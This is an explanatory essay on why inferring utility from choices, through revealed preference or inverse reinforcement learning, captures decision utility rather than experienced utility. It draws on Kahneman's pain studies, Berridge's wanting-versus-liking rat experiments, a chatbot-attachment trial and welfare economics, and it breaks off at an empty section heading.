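# Why revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning recover decision utility rather than experienced utility

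## Decision utility, experienced utility and learning from choices

Economists use revealed preference to infer the utility of each good from a person's purchases. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from her behaviour. Both methods produce numbers for how much each outcome weighs in her decisions, which is her decision utility. Her experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while she lives through it. The two are often similar, but they can differ.

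*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) illustrates the difference between decision utility and experienced utility with an example suggested by the economist Paul Romer. A man with profound amnesia has two toasters. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left gives him an electric shock when he takes the toast out. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he expects no harm from either toaster and doesn't mind which he uses. Someone who logged his breakfasts for a year would find no preference and would have to conclude that the toasters are worth the same to him, even though the left one hurts him every time he uses it.

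The amnesia makes this an extreme case, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that people with ordinary memories make similar choices. They cite experiments in which participants went through two unpleasant episodes and most chose to repeat the one with more pain.

### Four kinds of utility

Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. A researcher can measure it by offering her options and observing which she takes, or by asking how much she would pay for each. If she will pay up to £4 for a coffee but only £2 for a tea, coffee has the higher decision utility for her, whether or not she enjoys it more.

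Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels as the person lives through it. Its smallest unit is the pleasure or distress of a single moment, which Kahneman and colleagues call instant utility. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate their experience as it happens, for instance by moving a sliding knob or by responding to a beeper at intervals through the day. Bodily signs such as slight changes of facial expression can supplement the ratings. Feelings are private, which is the usual objection to measuring them, but psychologists have long measured other private experiences, such as loudness and warmth, because people's reports rise and fall with the physical stimulus in an orderly way that is similar from one person to the next. Pleasure and distress, like temperature, also have a recognisable neutral point, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", which gives the scale a natural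 zero.

Most outcomes last longer than a moment, so the moments need adding up. The economist Francis Edgeworth imagined in 1881 a machine that would trace the height of a person's pleasure continuously, and he took the area under the curve as the quantity of happiness. Kahneman and colleagues give conditions under which a rule of this kind follows. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode must change nothing. Raising the feeling at any moment must never make the whole worse. And if one part of an episode gives way to a better part, the whole must get better. Grant these (and a technical condition of continuity), and the proper score for an episode of length *T* is

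$$\int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

where *u(t)* is instant utility at time *t* and *v* is a function that never decreases and gives zero to the neutral point. Ten minutes of a steady ache then count for twice as much as five, and it makes no difference whether a bad patch comes early or late. They call this score total utility. It is a standard for how an episode should be scored from the feelings it contained, and they do not claim that people score their own episodes this way.

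Remembered utility is a person's later overall judgement of how good or bad an episode was, measured by asking her afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues class it as a retrospective form of experienced utility. Because memories can be distorted, it is safer to reserve "experienced utility" for the feeling at the time. The man with the toasters, for example, has many painful mornings but no bad memories of them.

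Predicted utility is how good or bad a person expects an outcome to feel. A researcher can ask someone on Monday how much she will enjoy a yogurt on Friday, then ask her on Friday, while she eats it, how much she is enjoying it. The difference between the two answers is her prediction error.

The four kinds of utility form a loop in ordinary life. A person eats at a restaurant, remembers how good it was, expects the next meal to be about that good, and decides on that basis whether to book again. Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, suggest that remembered utility is perhaps the main source of predicted utility for anything a person has tried before. So experience can only teach her to pursue what she remembers as good. An error at any point in the loop can affect what she chooses.

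### How the word "utility" changed its meaning

When Jeremy Bentham wrote about utility in 1789, he meant pleasure and pain. He called them the "sovereign masters" of mankind and held that they both show people what they ought to do and determine what they will do. So for Bentham, the same quantity could be used to explain a choice and to judge whether it was a good one.

Nineteenth-century economists still used "utility" to mean the pleasure and pain people experience. Their successors gradually dropped this usage, and Kahneman and colleagues report two standard arguments for doing so. The first is that nobody can observe or measure another person's feelings. The second is that measuring them is unnecessary, because a rational person who cares about enjoyment will choose whatever she enjoys most, so her choices already contain all the information an economist could want. In 1938 Paul Samuelson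 set out a way to base the theory of consumer demand on observed purchases, without first measuring satisfaction. Utility came to mean a weight that economists infer from choices and then use to explain choices.

These two arguments are in tension. If feelings can't be measured, nobody can check whether people choose what they enjoy most, and the second argument has to be taken on trust. Kahneman and colleagues consider this perhaps the most serious drawback of the change. Economists came to treat the claim that people maximise utility as a fixed assumption for interpreting other facts, when they could have tested it with a separate measure of experience. Kahneman and colleagues guessed that the claim would prove a good approximation in many situations and fail badly in others.

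They did not propose a full return to Bentham. Pleasure is one standard for judging an outcome, and they say that deciding when it is the right one requires a separate value judgement.

### Wanting and liking

A second pair of terms, liking and wanting, comes from neuroscience, mainly from Kent Berridge's work at the University of Michigan. Liking is the pleasure of receiving a reward. Wanting, technically called incentive salience, is a motivational pull towards a reward or a cue for it, such as a smell or a sound, and it can occur without pleasure. For example, someone walks past a bakery with no thought of food, smells the ovens, and suddenly craves a pastry. Two streets later the urge has gone, though her beliefs about pastries may not have changed at all.

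Berridge and his colleagues usually put "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks. Dayan (2022) explains in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* that the marks distinguish the technical quantities from the words' vaguer everyday meanings and from people's self-reports. Everyday wanting is a conscious desire for a particular thing, which the person normally expects to like, whereas incentive salience, the technical sense of "wanting", requires no conscious goal. The two kinds of desire also seem to depend on partly different brain systems. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) restate their 1993 claim that dopamine systems deep in the brain produce "wanting" for drugs and other rewards but not the pleasure of consuming them, and that in vulnerable people drugs can sensitise these systems for a long time,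 which increases only the "wanting".

Wanting corresponds roughly to decision utility and liking to experienced utility, but the terms are not equivalent. The title of one paper on heroin and cocaine, *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)*, pairs them in this way. Berridge and Aldridge caution that wanting may be just one component of decision utility, which is the whole weight an outcome carries in a choice, whatever the source. A sudden urge can contribute to that weight, and so can a considered plan or an expectation of pleasure. Liking is narrower than experienced utility, since an electric shock or a dull afternoon has an experienced utility too. Researchers study liking in rats by counting the tongue movements that a sweet taste sets off, and they allow that these reactions might occur without conscious feeling, whereas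 experienced utility is by definition felt.

In these terms, the toaster and a craving are different kinds of failure. The man with amnesia picks the left-hand toaster because he expects it to be harmless. His decision utility agrees with his predicted utility, but the prediction is false, so a warning note on the toaster could solve his problem.

Suppose a man who gave up smoking a year ago smells tobacco outside a pub. He expects a cigarette to taste stale and leave him annoyed with himself, but he smokes one anyway, and it does taste stale. His prediction was correct, but his decision utility for the cigarette was higher than his predicted utility. Berridge and Aldridge reserve the word "irrational" for cases like this, where someone pursues a thing more than they expect to like it. They don't count acting on a mistaken expectation as irrational.

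Whether real cravings are ever this free of false expectation is an empirical question, and not everyone accepts the separation. Berridge (2023) concedes that desire usually matches predicted gain so closely that some researchers define it as just a prediction of gain. He argues against them that incentive salience can make a person desire even outcomes they remember as bad and predict will be bad again. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls argues instead that genes that specify a reward as a goal have to produce both the effort to get it and the emotion on getting it, so one specification should account for both. If Rolls is right, cases like the smoker's may be rarer than Berridge supposes, or may need a different explanation. The toaster case doesn't depend on who is right, because it needs only a wrong expectation.

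### Learning from choices

Revealed preference means inferring what a person prefers from what she chooses. A shopper who can afford an apple or an orange, but not both, buys the orange. Those two fruits are her menu, the set of options open to her, and the economist infers that she prefers the orange. If she buys the apple from the same menu the next day, either her tastes have changed or no single strict ranking fits her. If her choices are consistent enough, the economist can represent them with a utility function that assigns, say, 2 to the orange and 1 to the apple. Any other two numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well.

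Computer scientists describe behaviour in slightly different terms, suited to choices that unfold over many steps. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the modeller treats the agent as trying to maximise the total over time. For a woman driving to work, a simple reward function might give −1 for every minute on the road and 0 for everything else. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Her policy might be to take the ring road unless the radio reports a jam.

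The word "reward" can be confusing here. A neuroscientist may use it for the sugar or the drug itself, or for the pleasure of consuming it. In a reward function, the reward is only a number in a model and need not correspond to any feeling.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would account for it. Suppose the ring road takes the driver 20 minutes, and the river road takes 30, including a stop at a bakery. She takes the river road every morning, whatever the traffic. A reward function that counts only minutes gives −20 for the ring road and −30 for the river road, so it predicts the wrong route. For her choice to be the best available, the reward function must assign at least +10 to something on the river road, and the obvious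 candidate is the pastry. Real systems use more elaborate formulas but follow the same logic. The function the method returns is called the learned reward.

She may love the pastry. Or the smell may draw her in every morning, even though she knows she will hardly enjoy eating it. She drives the same route and makes the same stop in both cases, so the learned reward for the pastry is +10 either way.

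Can an observer tell how good a person's choices feel to her from those choices alone? If not, what assumptions about how she chooses, or what other kind of evidence, would the observer need?

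## Experiments that measured choice and enjoyment separately

Choices alone can't reveal a gap between choosing and enjoying, so an experimenter has to measure the two separately and check whether they change together. Psychologists have done this with rats, hospital patients, drug users and people talking to chatbots.

### Measuring liking and wanting in rats

Rats can't rate their pleasure, so researchers measure how they react to tastes. They run a solution into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube, film the rat from below, and count its reactions while playing the video in slow motion. Sugar makes a rat stick out its tongue rhythmically and lick its paws, while bitter quinine makes it gape, shake its head and flail its forelimbs. Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, give the main reason for treating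 these reactions as a measure of liking: many of the things that change people's ratings of a taste change the reactions in the same direction. Hunger, for example, makes rats react more positively to food and makes people rate it as more pleasant. The rat does nothing to obtain the taste, so the count doesn't depend on how hard it would have worked for it.

Researchers measure wanting by what a rat does to get something, such as how often it presses a lever, or whether it approaches a cue or climbs over an obstacle. Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning use this kind of behaviour as their data.

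### Pursuit without pleasure

Wyvell and Berridge measured choice and enjoyment separately to study dopamine. They taught rats that one lever delivered sugar pellets and a second lever did nothing. In separate sessions, with the levers locked, a light came on for 30 seconds and three free pellets followed. On test days, they injected amphetamine, which boosts dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain. They then gave the rats access to the levers and occasionally switched on the light. No sugar arrived during these tests, so the drug could not increase pressing by making the pellets taste better. The light came on whether or not the rats were pressing, so it did not reward pressing either.

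The light by itself made the rats press the sugar lever more. Amphetamine strengthened this effect, more so at higher doses, and raised pressing during the light by up to 400%. When the light went off, pressing dropped back to roughly its undrugged rate. Amphetamine had a similar effect on another group of rats, which had learned to expect sugar after a sound from a speaker on the wall. This suggests that the first group had not simply been drawn towards a lamp on the lever.

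Wyvell and Berridge then gave the same doses to different rats and ran a mixture of sugar and quinine into their mouths. Because the mixture was bittersweet, the rats' reactions could shift in either direction. Positive reactions did not increase at any dose and, if anything, fell slightly. The method can detect an increase, since morphine injected at a similar site makes rats react more positively to sugar.

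An observer who had only the lever counts would conclude that sugar becomes several times more valuable to a drugged rat while the light is on. That would be a fair estimate of the rat's decision utility at that moment, but nothing in its facial reactions suggests that it enjoyed sugar any more. The second experiment used only 11 rats, so its failure to find an increase is fairly weak evidence by itself, but other studies support the same conclusion. Wyvell and Berridge cite experiments in which rats lost up to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain systems and still reacted to sweet tastes as positively as before. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, describes animals that had an excess of one type of dopamine receptor and were less willing to work for a reward, although their liking reactions were intact.

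The rats in these experiments had enjoyed sugar many times, so their craving might have been a memory of past pleasure, amplified by the drug. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a rat could crave something it had only ever disliked. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who proposed the incentive-sensitisation theory with Berridge.) Whenever a particular metal lever slid into the cage, a pulse of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth. After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats turned away when the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

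The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the lever, the rats' cue for salt, without giving any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it within seconds and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, although they had not tasted salt since the injection and remembered its taste only as disgusting.

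The rats wanted salt that they had not liked before, but the experiment doesn't show wanting without liking. When they finally tasted the salt that day, they showed 40 times as many positive reactions as on any earlier day, so an observer who inferred from their approach that they would now enjoy it would have been right. Most had already begun to make such reactions to the lever itself. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, concede the same limitation in a related salt experiment, where wanting and liking rose together.

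The observer would also reach different conclusions about whether salt was valuable to rats in the same bodily state, depending on which behaviour she watched. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier studies, salt-deprived rats did not perform actions that had previously earned salt until they had tasted it again and found it good. By contrast, the rats' behaviour towards the lever cue changed immediately.

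The best evidence for wanting with no liking at all comes from Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. They used a virus to make neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, fire in response to laser light. A metal rod wrapped in electrified wire stuck out from the cage wall, and the laser came on whenever a rat moved within two centimetres of it. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. The other rats kept coming back, taking an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, in 20-minute sessions. Many chewed the rod and took shocks to the mouth. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it, about five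 times each.

There are several ways this could have happened without the rats wanting something painful, and Warlow and colleagues tested most of them:

- The laser might have felt good in itself. But when the rats could switch it on by touching a harmless metal spout, 22 of 29 showed little interest.
- The laser might have made them approach or chew any nearby object. But they ignored a wooden block and an unelectrified copy of the rod.
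- The laser might have numbed the pain. But the rats flinched at each shock just as the control rats did, and in a separate test with unavoidable shocks the laser increased their fear. Warlow and colleagues allow that a few rats may have had some numbness in the mouth.

With the laser off, most of the rats soon lost interest in the rod. Warlow and colleagues distinguish "wanting what hurts" from "wanting to be hurt". The rats sniffed closely at the rod and sometimes seemed to hold back a paw, so the rod attracted them, but the shock may have been only a result of getting too close.

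An observer who recorded only where the rats went would have to assign the rod a positive reward, large enough to outweigh the effort of the climb. The rats' flinches suggest that they did not enjoy the rod, but a method that infers reward only from choices leaves this evidence out.

The same laser could also shift rats' choices between two rewards. Control rats chose about equally between sugar and intravenous cocaine. When the researchers paired the laser with sugar, rats chose sugar about 87% of the time, and when they paired it with cocaine, other rats chose cocaine about as often. In an earlier study, this kind of stimulation had not increased liking reactions to sugar. In a revealed-preference analysis, the two groups would appear to have strong and opposite tastes, even though the laser pairing had produced the difference.

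These experiments used lasers and brain injections to establish that effort and pleasure can separate in a mammal's brain. They can't show how often this happens when people make ordinary choices, such as what to eat for lunch.

### Memories of pain

In people, the clearest gap between choice and experience comes from an experiment on pain rather than craving. Kahneman and colleagues describe 32 volunteers who each went through two trials. In the short trial, a volunteer kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand spent the same 60 seconds at 14°C, then another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C, which is still painful but slightly less so. Half the volunteers had the short trial first. Later each volunteer chose which trial to repeat, and 69% chose the long one. In a second group of 37, who did not rate their pain during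 the trials, 65% chose the long one.

The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more. No volunteer described the last half-minute as pleasurable, and all of them pulled their hands out as soon as they could. Most also knew which trial had lasted longer.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by the peak-end rule. People remember an episode roughly as the average of its worst (or best) moment and its final moments, and its length hardly counts. For 21 of the 32 volunteers, pain fell clearly during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 on a 14-point scale to 4.4. Suppose, for simplicity, that 8.5 was also their worst moment. The remembered badness of each trial is then

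$$\text{short: } \frac{8.5+8.5}{2}=8.5 \qquad\qquad \text{long: } \frac{8.5+4.4}{2}=6.45$$

so the long trial should seem milder in memory. Adding up the pain moment by moment gives the opposite answer. If the pain fell steadily, the extra 30 seconds averaged 6.45 points, which adds about 190 point-seconds to everything the short trial contained. Of these 21 volunteers, 17 chose to repeat the long trial. Of the 11 whose pain did not clearly fall, only 5 did.

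The rule also predicted how colonoscopy patients in Toronto remembered the procedure. They rated their discomfort every minute and judged the whole procedure afterwards. The average of their peak and final ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with that later judgement. The length of the procedure had a correlation of only 0.03, even though it varied widely (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13). In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. The added minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the moments before it, and the patients given the extra minute remembered the procedure as less bad.

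An economist who saw only which cold-water trial people chose to repeat would conclude that most prefer the 90-second trial to the 60-second one. Since the first 60 seconds are the same in both, she would have to infer that the last 30 seconds benefited them. Observing more choices might not correct her mistake. In a similar experiment with loud noise, people preferred ten seconds at 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66 decibels to the ten seconds alone, and this pattern did not change over ten decisions.

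However, this mistaken preference appears when people compare two memories. When Kahneman's group instead described a long and a short episode side by side and asked which was better, almost everyone chose the short one. The experiments also used brief episodes that people sat through passively, and none mixed pleasure with pain, so the peak-end rule may apply less well to a holiday or a year in a job.

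### Drugs and chatbots

The rat experiments suggest that an addict might keep taking a drug that he no longer enjoys. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reviews a study of people in Rome who had misused both heroin and cocaine for about 15 years on average. The researchers showed them a diagram of moods, with one axis from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from low to high energy, and asked them to point to how each drug made them feel at home and elsewhere. In some settings, almost two thirds said that cocaine made them feel mainly bad, yet they had kept using it.

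This evidence is less direct than a rat's flinch because the participants reported remembered utility, which the cold-water trials give good reason to distrust. A drug that mostly feels bad might also offer a few seconds of intense pleasure, or people might take it for some effect other than pleasure.

The review's main finding is that choice and enjoyment moved together. Users remembered heroin as more pleasant at home and cocaine as more pleasant away from home, and they preferred to use each drug where it felt better. Rats showed a similar pattern in their ultrasonic calls, which they also make during play and sex. An observer of these users' choices could therefore correctly infer where each drug felt better, but would be wrong to infer that cocaine must have felt good overall because people paid for it.

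A much larger experiment measured wanting and liking over time, for chatbots rather than drugs. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one language model that differed in how strongly they encouraged friendship with the user. The friendliest version expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers made these versions by strengthening or reversing a pattern in the model's internal activity. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

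After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the friendly versions were rated 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because ratings had fallen slightly for the friendly versions and risen slightly for the cold ones. Signs of attachment increased, however. The sadness participants reported when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all the versions, and faster with the friendlier ones. The friendly versions also increased people's intentions to seek companionship from AI in future. Over the four weeks, participants felt less understood by the model, and their psychological and social health showed no detectable benefit.

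Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting and liking beginning to separate. But the changes were small: ratings of the friendly versions fell by about 0.17 points a session, or roughly 3 points out of 100 over the month, and people still found them more engaging than the cold versions at the end. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The trial set the schedule of conversations, so it measured wanting mostly through participants' reports of their feelings and intentions. A behavioural measure based on saying goodbye to the model showed no average difference between the friendly and cold versions.

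If people seek out a chatbot more as they grow attached to it, an observer counting their visits would infer that they were enjoying it more. Judging the whole month by their reaction to the first conversation would be a related mistake. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train AI models on such short-term preferences, which overestimate how engaging people will find a friendly model later.

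### Choosing something other than happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) give a reason for caution before concluding from these experiments that people are bad at choosing what is good for them. They presented survey respondents with pairs of hypothetical options and asked which option in each pair they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. In one scenario, a job paying $80,000 a year allows about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and another pays $140,000 but involves unusual hours and less sleep.

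People usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. The exceptions were systematic. Even after the researchers controlled for expected well-being, people's stated choices depended on how much they expected each option to give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives, a happy family and social status.

Someone who takes the tiring job to pay for her children's education may know exactly how tired she will be. Her decision utility for the job is higher than its predicted utility, as it was for the smoker outside the pub, but few people would call her choice a craving or a mistake. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests that scientists who treat such choices as errors may have misunderstood what people want.

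*Ecological Engineering*, a paper on changing our surroundings to help us reach our goals, makes a common argument about money. It takes people's strong preference for income, as shown by their choices, as initial evidence that they believe more income will make them happier. Since income raises happiness less than they seem to think, the paper concludes that they forecast their feelings badly. They may well do so, because people tend to underestimate how quickly they will get used to a change. But the choices alone don't establish this, because people who want money for their families or for status could choose the higher salary even if they forecast perfectly how happy it would make them.

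The survey compared hypothetical choices with predicted utility. It could not measure experienced utility, because no respondent went on to take either job. A person can choose exactly what she expects to enjoy and then not enjoy it. Close agreement between choices and forecasts is therefore good evidence that people try to be happy, but much weaker evidence that they succeed.

### Four kinds of gap

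Suppose a woman takes the $140,000 job, and ratings she makes through the day show that she enjoys her weeks less than she would have in the other job. This could have happened in at least four ways.

She may have expected the money to delight her for years and not foreseen how soon she would get used to it. Talking to people already in the job might have changed her mind.

Her memory may have been biased. Years ago she had a similar job that was miserable for months but ended with a generous bonus and a good party, and she remembers it fondly. A biased memory also leads to a wrong forecast, but it is harder to correct because she is misled by the very experience she should have learned from. A diary from the time might help.

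Seeing the salary on the page may have made her want the job, even though she correctly predicted that she would be unhappy. The evidence for this kind of craving is much better for drugs than for salaries. In that case, the conversation and the diary wouldn't help, because they would only confirm what she already believed, but putting the letter in a drawer for a week might help.

Or she may have had an aim other than enjoyment, such as supporting her parents. In that case, she forecast her feelings correctly, did not act on a sudden urge, and would sign the contract again on reflection, so her choice was not a mistake.

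The signed contract is consistent with all four explanations of the woman's choice. An observer who sees only the contract learns that she ranked the better-paid job higher, but not whether she needs information, a diary, a week's delay or no help.

### An evolutionary explanation

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, and Kahneman and colleagues point out that this need not produce animals that get as much pleasure as possible over their lives. They cite an old experiment in which rats' fear of repeated electric shocks increased with the strength of the shocks but not with their duration. Perhaps knowing how bad a danger can get is more useful to a rat than remembering the total pain.

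The economists Robson and Samuelson argue in *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* that natural selection could favour two separate utilities. They start with the advantage of letting present feelings depend on past experience. Suppose a forager's pleasure adjusts to what she is used to. After a rich season, an ordinary meal no longer delights her, so she keeps looking for a better one. But if she foresees that she will soon get used to plenty, she has less reason to work for it now, because next year will feel much the same either way.

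Separating the two utilities reduces this conflict. Her experienced utility can keep adjusting, while her decision utility for next year's plenty is as high as if the enjoyment would last. She works hard for it, enjoys it less than her effort implied, and leaves more descendants than a neighbour who foresaw the disappointment and didn't make the effort. On this account, decision utility would routinely overestimate experienced utility, as psychologists report it does.

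Rolls objected to separating wanting from liking on the grounds that genes which specify a reward should produce the effort and the emotion together. Robson and Samuelson describe conditions in which selection could favour keeping them apart. Their argument applies best to pleasures that fade as people get used to them. It has no obvious bearing on the cold-water trials, in which people chose the longer trial because they remembered it as less painful.

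## The assumption that what is chosen benefits the chooser

If a woman books a week in Lisbon when she could have had a week in Oslo for the same money, most economists would conclude that Lisbon is better for her. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) describe two steps in this reasoning, which is standard in welfare economics. It assumes that her choices reveal rational preferences, then judges her welfare by how well those preferences are satisfied. The utility function that represents her bookings therefore also serves as a measure of her welfare. Dalton and Ghosal similarly observe that economists assume the preferences they infer from a person's choices are identical to the ones that represent her best interests.

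If "better for her" is meant to say anything about how the week will go, those two steps contain at least five premises:

1. Her choices are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them.
2. That function expresses her preferences, and not merely her behaviour.
3. She prefers what she expects to benefit her.
4. Her expectations are right.
5. The benefit of an outcome does not depend on the menu she chose it from.

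An economist can test the first premise against a record of a person's choices. The record can't settle the other four, so he has to assume them or support them with other evidence.

### Consistent choices

*Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) quotes Paul Samuelson's 1947 rule that every assumption in the theory of demand either "places restrictions on our empirical data or is meaningless". He also thought welfare economics needed only the order in which a person ranks things, and gained nothing from measuring how much more she prefers one to another. The economist Dennis Robertson had defended such measurements, and Samuelson joked in a eulogy for him that Robertson could almost make you believe in them.

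Consistent choices meet Samuelson's standard. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state the condition for someone who picks one option from each menu. If she chooses *c(B)* from menu *B*, she must choose it again from any smaller menu *A* that is drawn from *B* and still contains it, so *c(A)* = *c(B)*. There is a ranking in which she always picks the highest available option if and only if she follows this rule on every menu. A utility function represents that ranking with numbers.

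Choices from two menus are enough to reveal a violation. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another, then uses a more complicated rule to choose from the rest. Suppose the Harbour has two stars and costs £60, the Airport has four stars and costs £90, and the Beach has three stars and costs £100. She likes the Beach more than the Harbour, and the Harbour more than the Airport. When all three have rooms, she rules out the Beach because the Airport has more stars and costs less, and she books the Harbour. If the Airport is full, she no longer has a reason to rule out the Beach, so she books it. Her method is systematic, but no utility function over hotels can represent it.

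The best defence of the premise is that such reversals happen within limits. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, notes that even in the theories economists build to explain odd behaviour, that behaviour generally retains substantial coherence.

A person can also pass the test without weighing her options. Bernheim cites a proof that anyone who chooses by working through a checklist will satisfy the consistency condition. A tenant might keep only the flats that allow dogs, then only those with a bath, and so on until one flat remains. An economist could write down a utility function for him, although he never weighed a bath against anything else.

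A consistent chooser could violate any of the other four premises without changing their choices. That makes the premises meaningless under Samuelson's rule, but only if "our empirical data" means choices alone.

### Behaviour and preference

Rubinstein and Salant distinguish two kinds of preference. A person's behavioural preferences are the ranking that reproduces her choices. Her mental preferences are her attitudes towards the options, which she can have even when she has no choice to make. For instance, she may prefer summer to winter although she cannot choose the season.

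Economists usually treat what a person chooses and what benefits her as identical, and in many cases this is reasonable. If someone chooses tea at home, at work and on trains, regardless of where it is on the tray, the simplest explanation is that she prefers tea.

In an example from Rubinstein and Salant, a manager receives the files of two candidates, A and B, piled alphabetically. He ignores what is in the files and chooses A because he prefers the top of a pile to the bottom. An observer would be wrong to infer that he considers A the better candidate. She could find this out by shuffling the pile, but she would first have to suspect that the order mattered. Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists should use details such as the order of a list when they can observe them.

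Shuffling would not help with their more extreme example, a man who consistently minimises his own happiness. Suppose a perfect happiness meter would read 3 when he walks, 2 when he reads and 1 when he watches television. He watches television whenever he can, reads if the set is broken, and walks only when he can do neither. His choices are consistent, and a utility function that assigns −1 to television, −2 to reading and −3 to walking represents them exactly. It ranks the activities in the reverse order of how happy they make him. Probably nobody lives like this, but the example shows that an observer can't infer preference from consistent behaviour without a further assumption.

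### Preference, expectation and benefit

When people buy a sandwich or book a holiday, they mostly aim at their own benefit. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, for example, people usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier.

The premise fails for someone who gives £500 to famine relief and spends her holiday at home, knowing that she would have enjoyed Lisbon more. A defender might reply that she wouldn't have made the gift unless it benefited her somehow, perhaps by easing her conscience. If he would say this whatever she told him about her reasons and feelings, he has defined benefit as whatever moves people to act, which makes the premise true by definition and uninformative about her. He would also have to say that the smoker outside the pub benefits from a cigarette he expects to dislike.

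The next premise is that her expectations are right. She knows better than an economist whether she burns easily or hates crowds, and if a hotel disappoints her, she can avoid it next time. But experience doesn't always correct people's judgements. Most of the cold-water volunteers chose to repeat the trial that involved more pain.

Kahneman and colleagues also describe an experiment with sixteen short films that had no plot. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes, and each participant saw one version of each film. The researchers then asked participants to help compile a tape of unpleasant clips by ranking them. The length of a clip had no effect on its ranking, even though participants had just watched the films and were explicitly told to minimise future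 viewers' overall discomfort.

One of the two traditional reasons for not checking choices against feelings is, in the wording that Kahneman and colleagues report, that "rational agents who wish to do so will optimize their hedonic experience". This assumes both that people aim at their own enjoyment and that they predict it correctly. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the people in their experiments on pain did not optimise it.

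They offer some evidence that different people use a scale of discomfort in the same way, which counters the other reason, that nobody can measure feelings. In the Toronto colonoscopy study, 53 patients gave no ratings during the procedure, and an observer estimated their discomfort every minute instead. The average of the observer's highest and final estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later judgements, about as high as for patients who rated themselves. This is good evidence that observers can measure acute pain, which tends to show, but weaker evidence that they can measure something like mild boredom with a job.

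### The same outcome from a different menu

An economist who sees someone choose tea over coffee may want to conclude that she would also benefit if her employer provided tea without offering a choice. He then has to assume that the benefit of the tea doesn't depend on whether she could have had something else, which is easy to believe for tea.

Bernheim gives a harder case, drawing on work by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. A man must either split a prize equally with a partner or keep it all. He splits it because he would feel guilty keeping it all. If someone else gave him the whole prize, he would have the money without the guilt and might be better off.

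Bernheim writes the man's well-being when he takes option *x* from menu *X* as

$$u = f(x) - \alpha\left[\max_{y \in X} g(y) - g(x)\right]$$

where *f(x)* is how good the option is for him apart from any guilt, *g(x)* is how virtuous it is, and *α* is how much guilt hurts. The part in brackets is the difference in virtue between the best option he could have taken and the one he took.

Suppose *f* is 50 for splitting and 100 for keeping, *g* is 1 for splitting and 0 for keeping, and *α* is 1,000. His well-being is 50 if he splits the prize and 100 − 1,000 = −900 if he keeps it, so he splits it. But if somebody else imposes the unequal division, his well-being is 100, because he has no guilt about rejecting a more virtuous option.

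A second version of the man differs only in that keeping the money is worth just 20 to him, even without guilt. He still splits when offered the same menu, because choosing to keep the money would give him −980 once guilt is included. But an imposed unequal division would leave him worse off, with 20 instead of 50. The two versions of the man make the same choice every time and pass the consistency test, but a planner who wants to help them would need to treat them differently.

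Offering him the chance to let someone else decide may not reveal which situation makes him better off. If he knows that the other person will give him the whole prize, he is still responsible for the outcome and may refuse out of guilt. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices alone can never show which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational choosers. Economists can avoid the problem by assuming that menus don't affect well-being, but that assumption also excludes ordinary feelings such as relief at not having to decide.

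### One pattern of choice with several explanations

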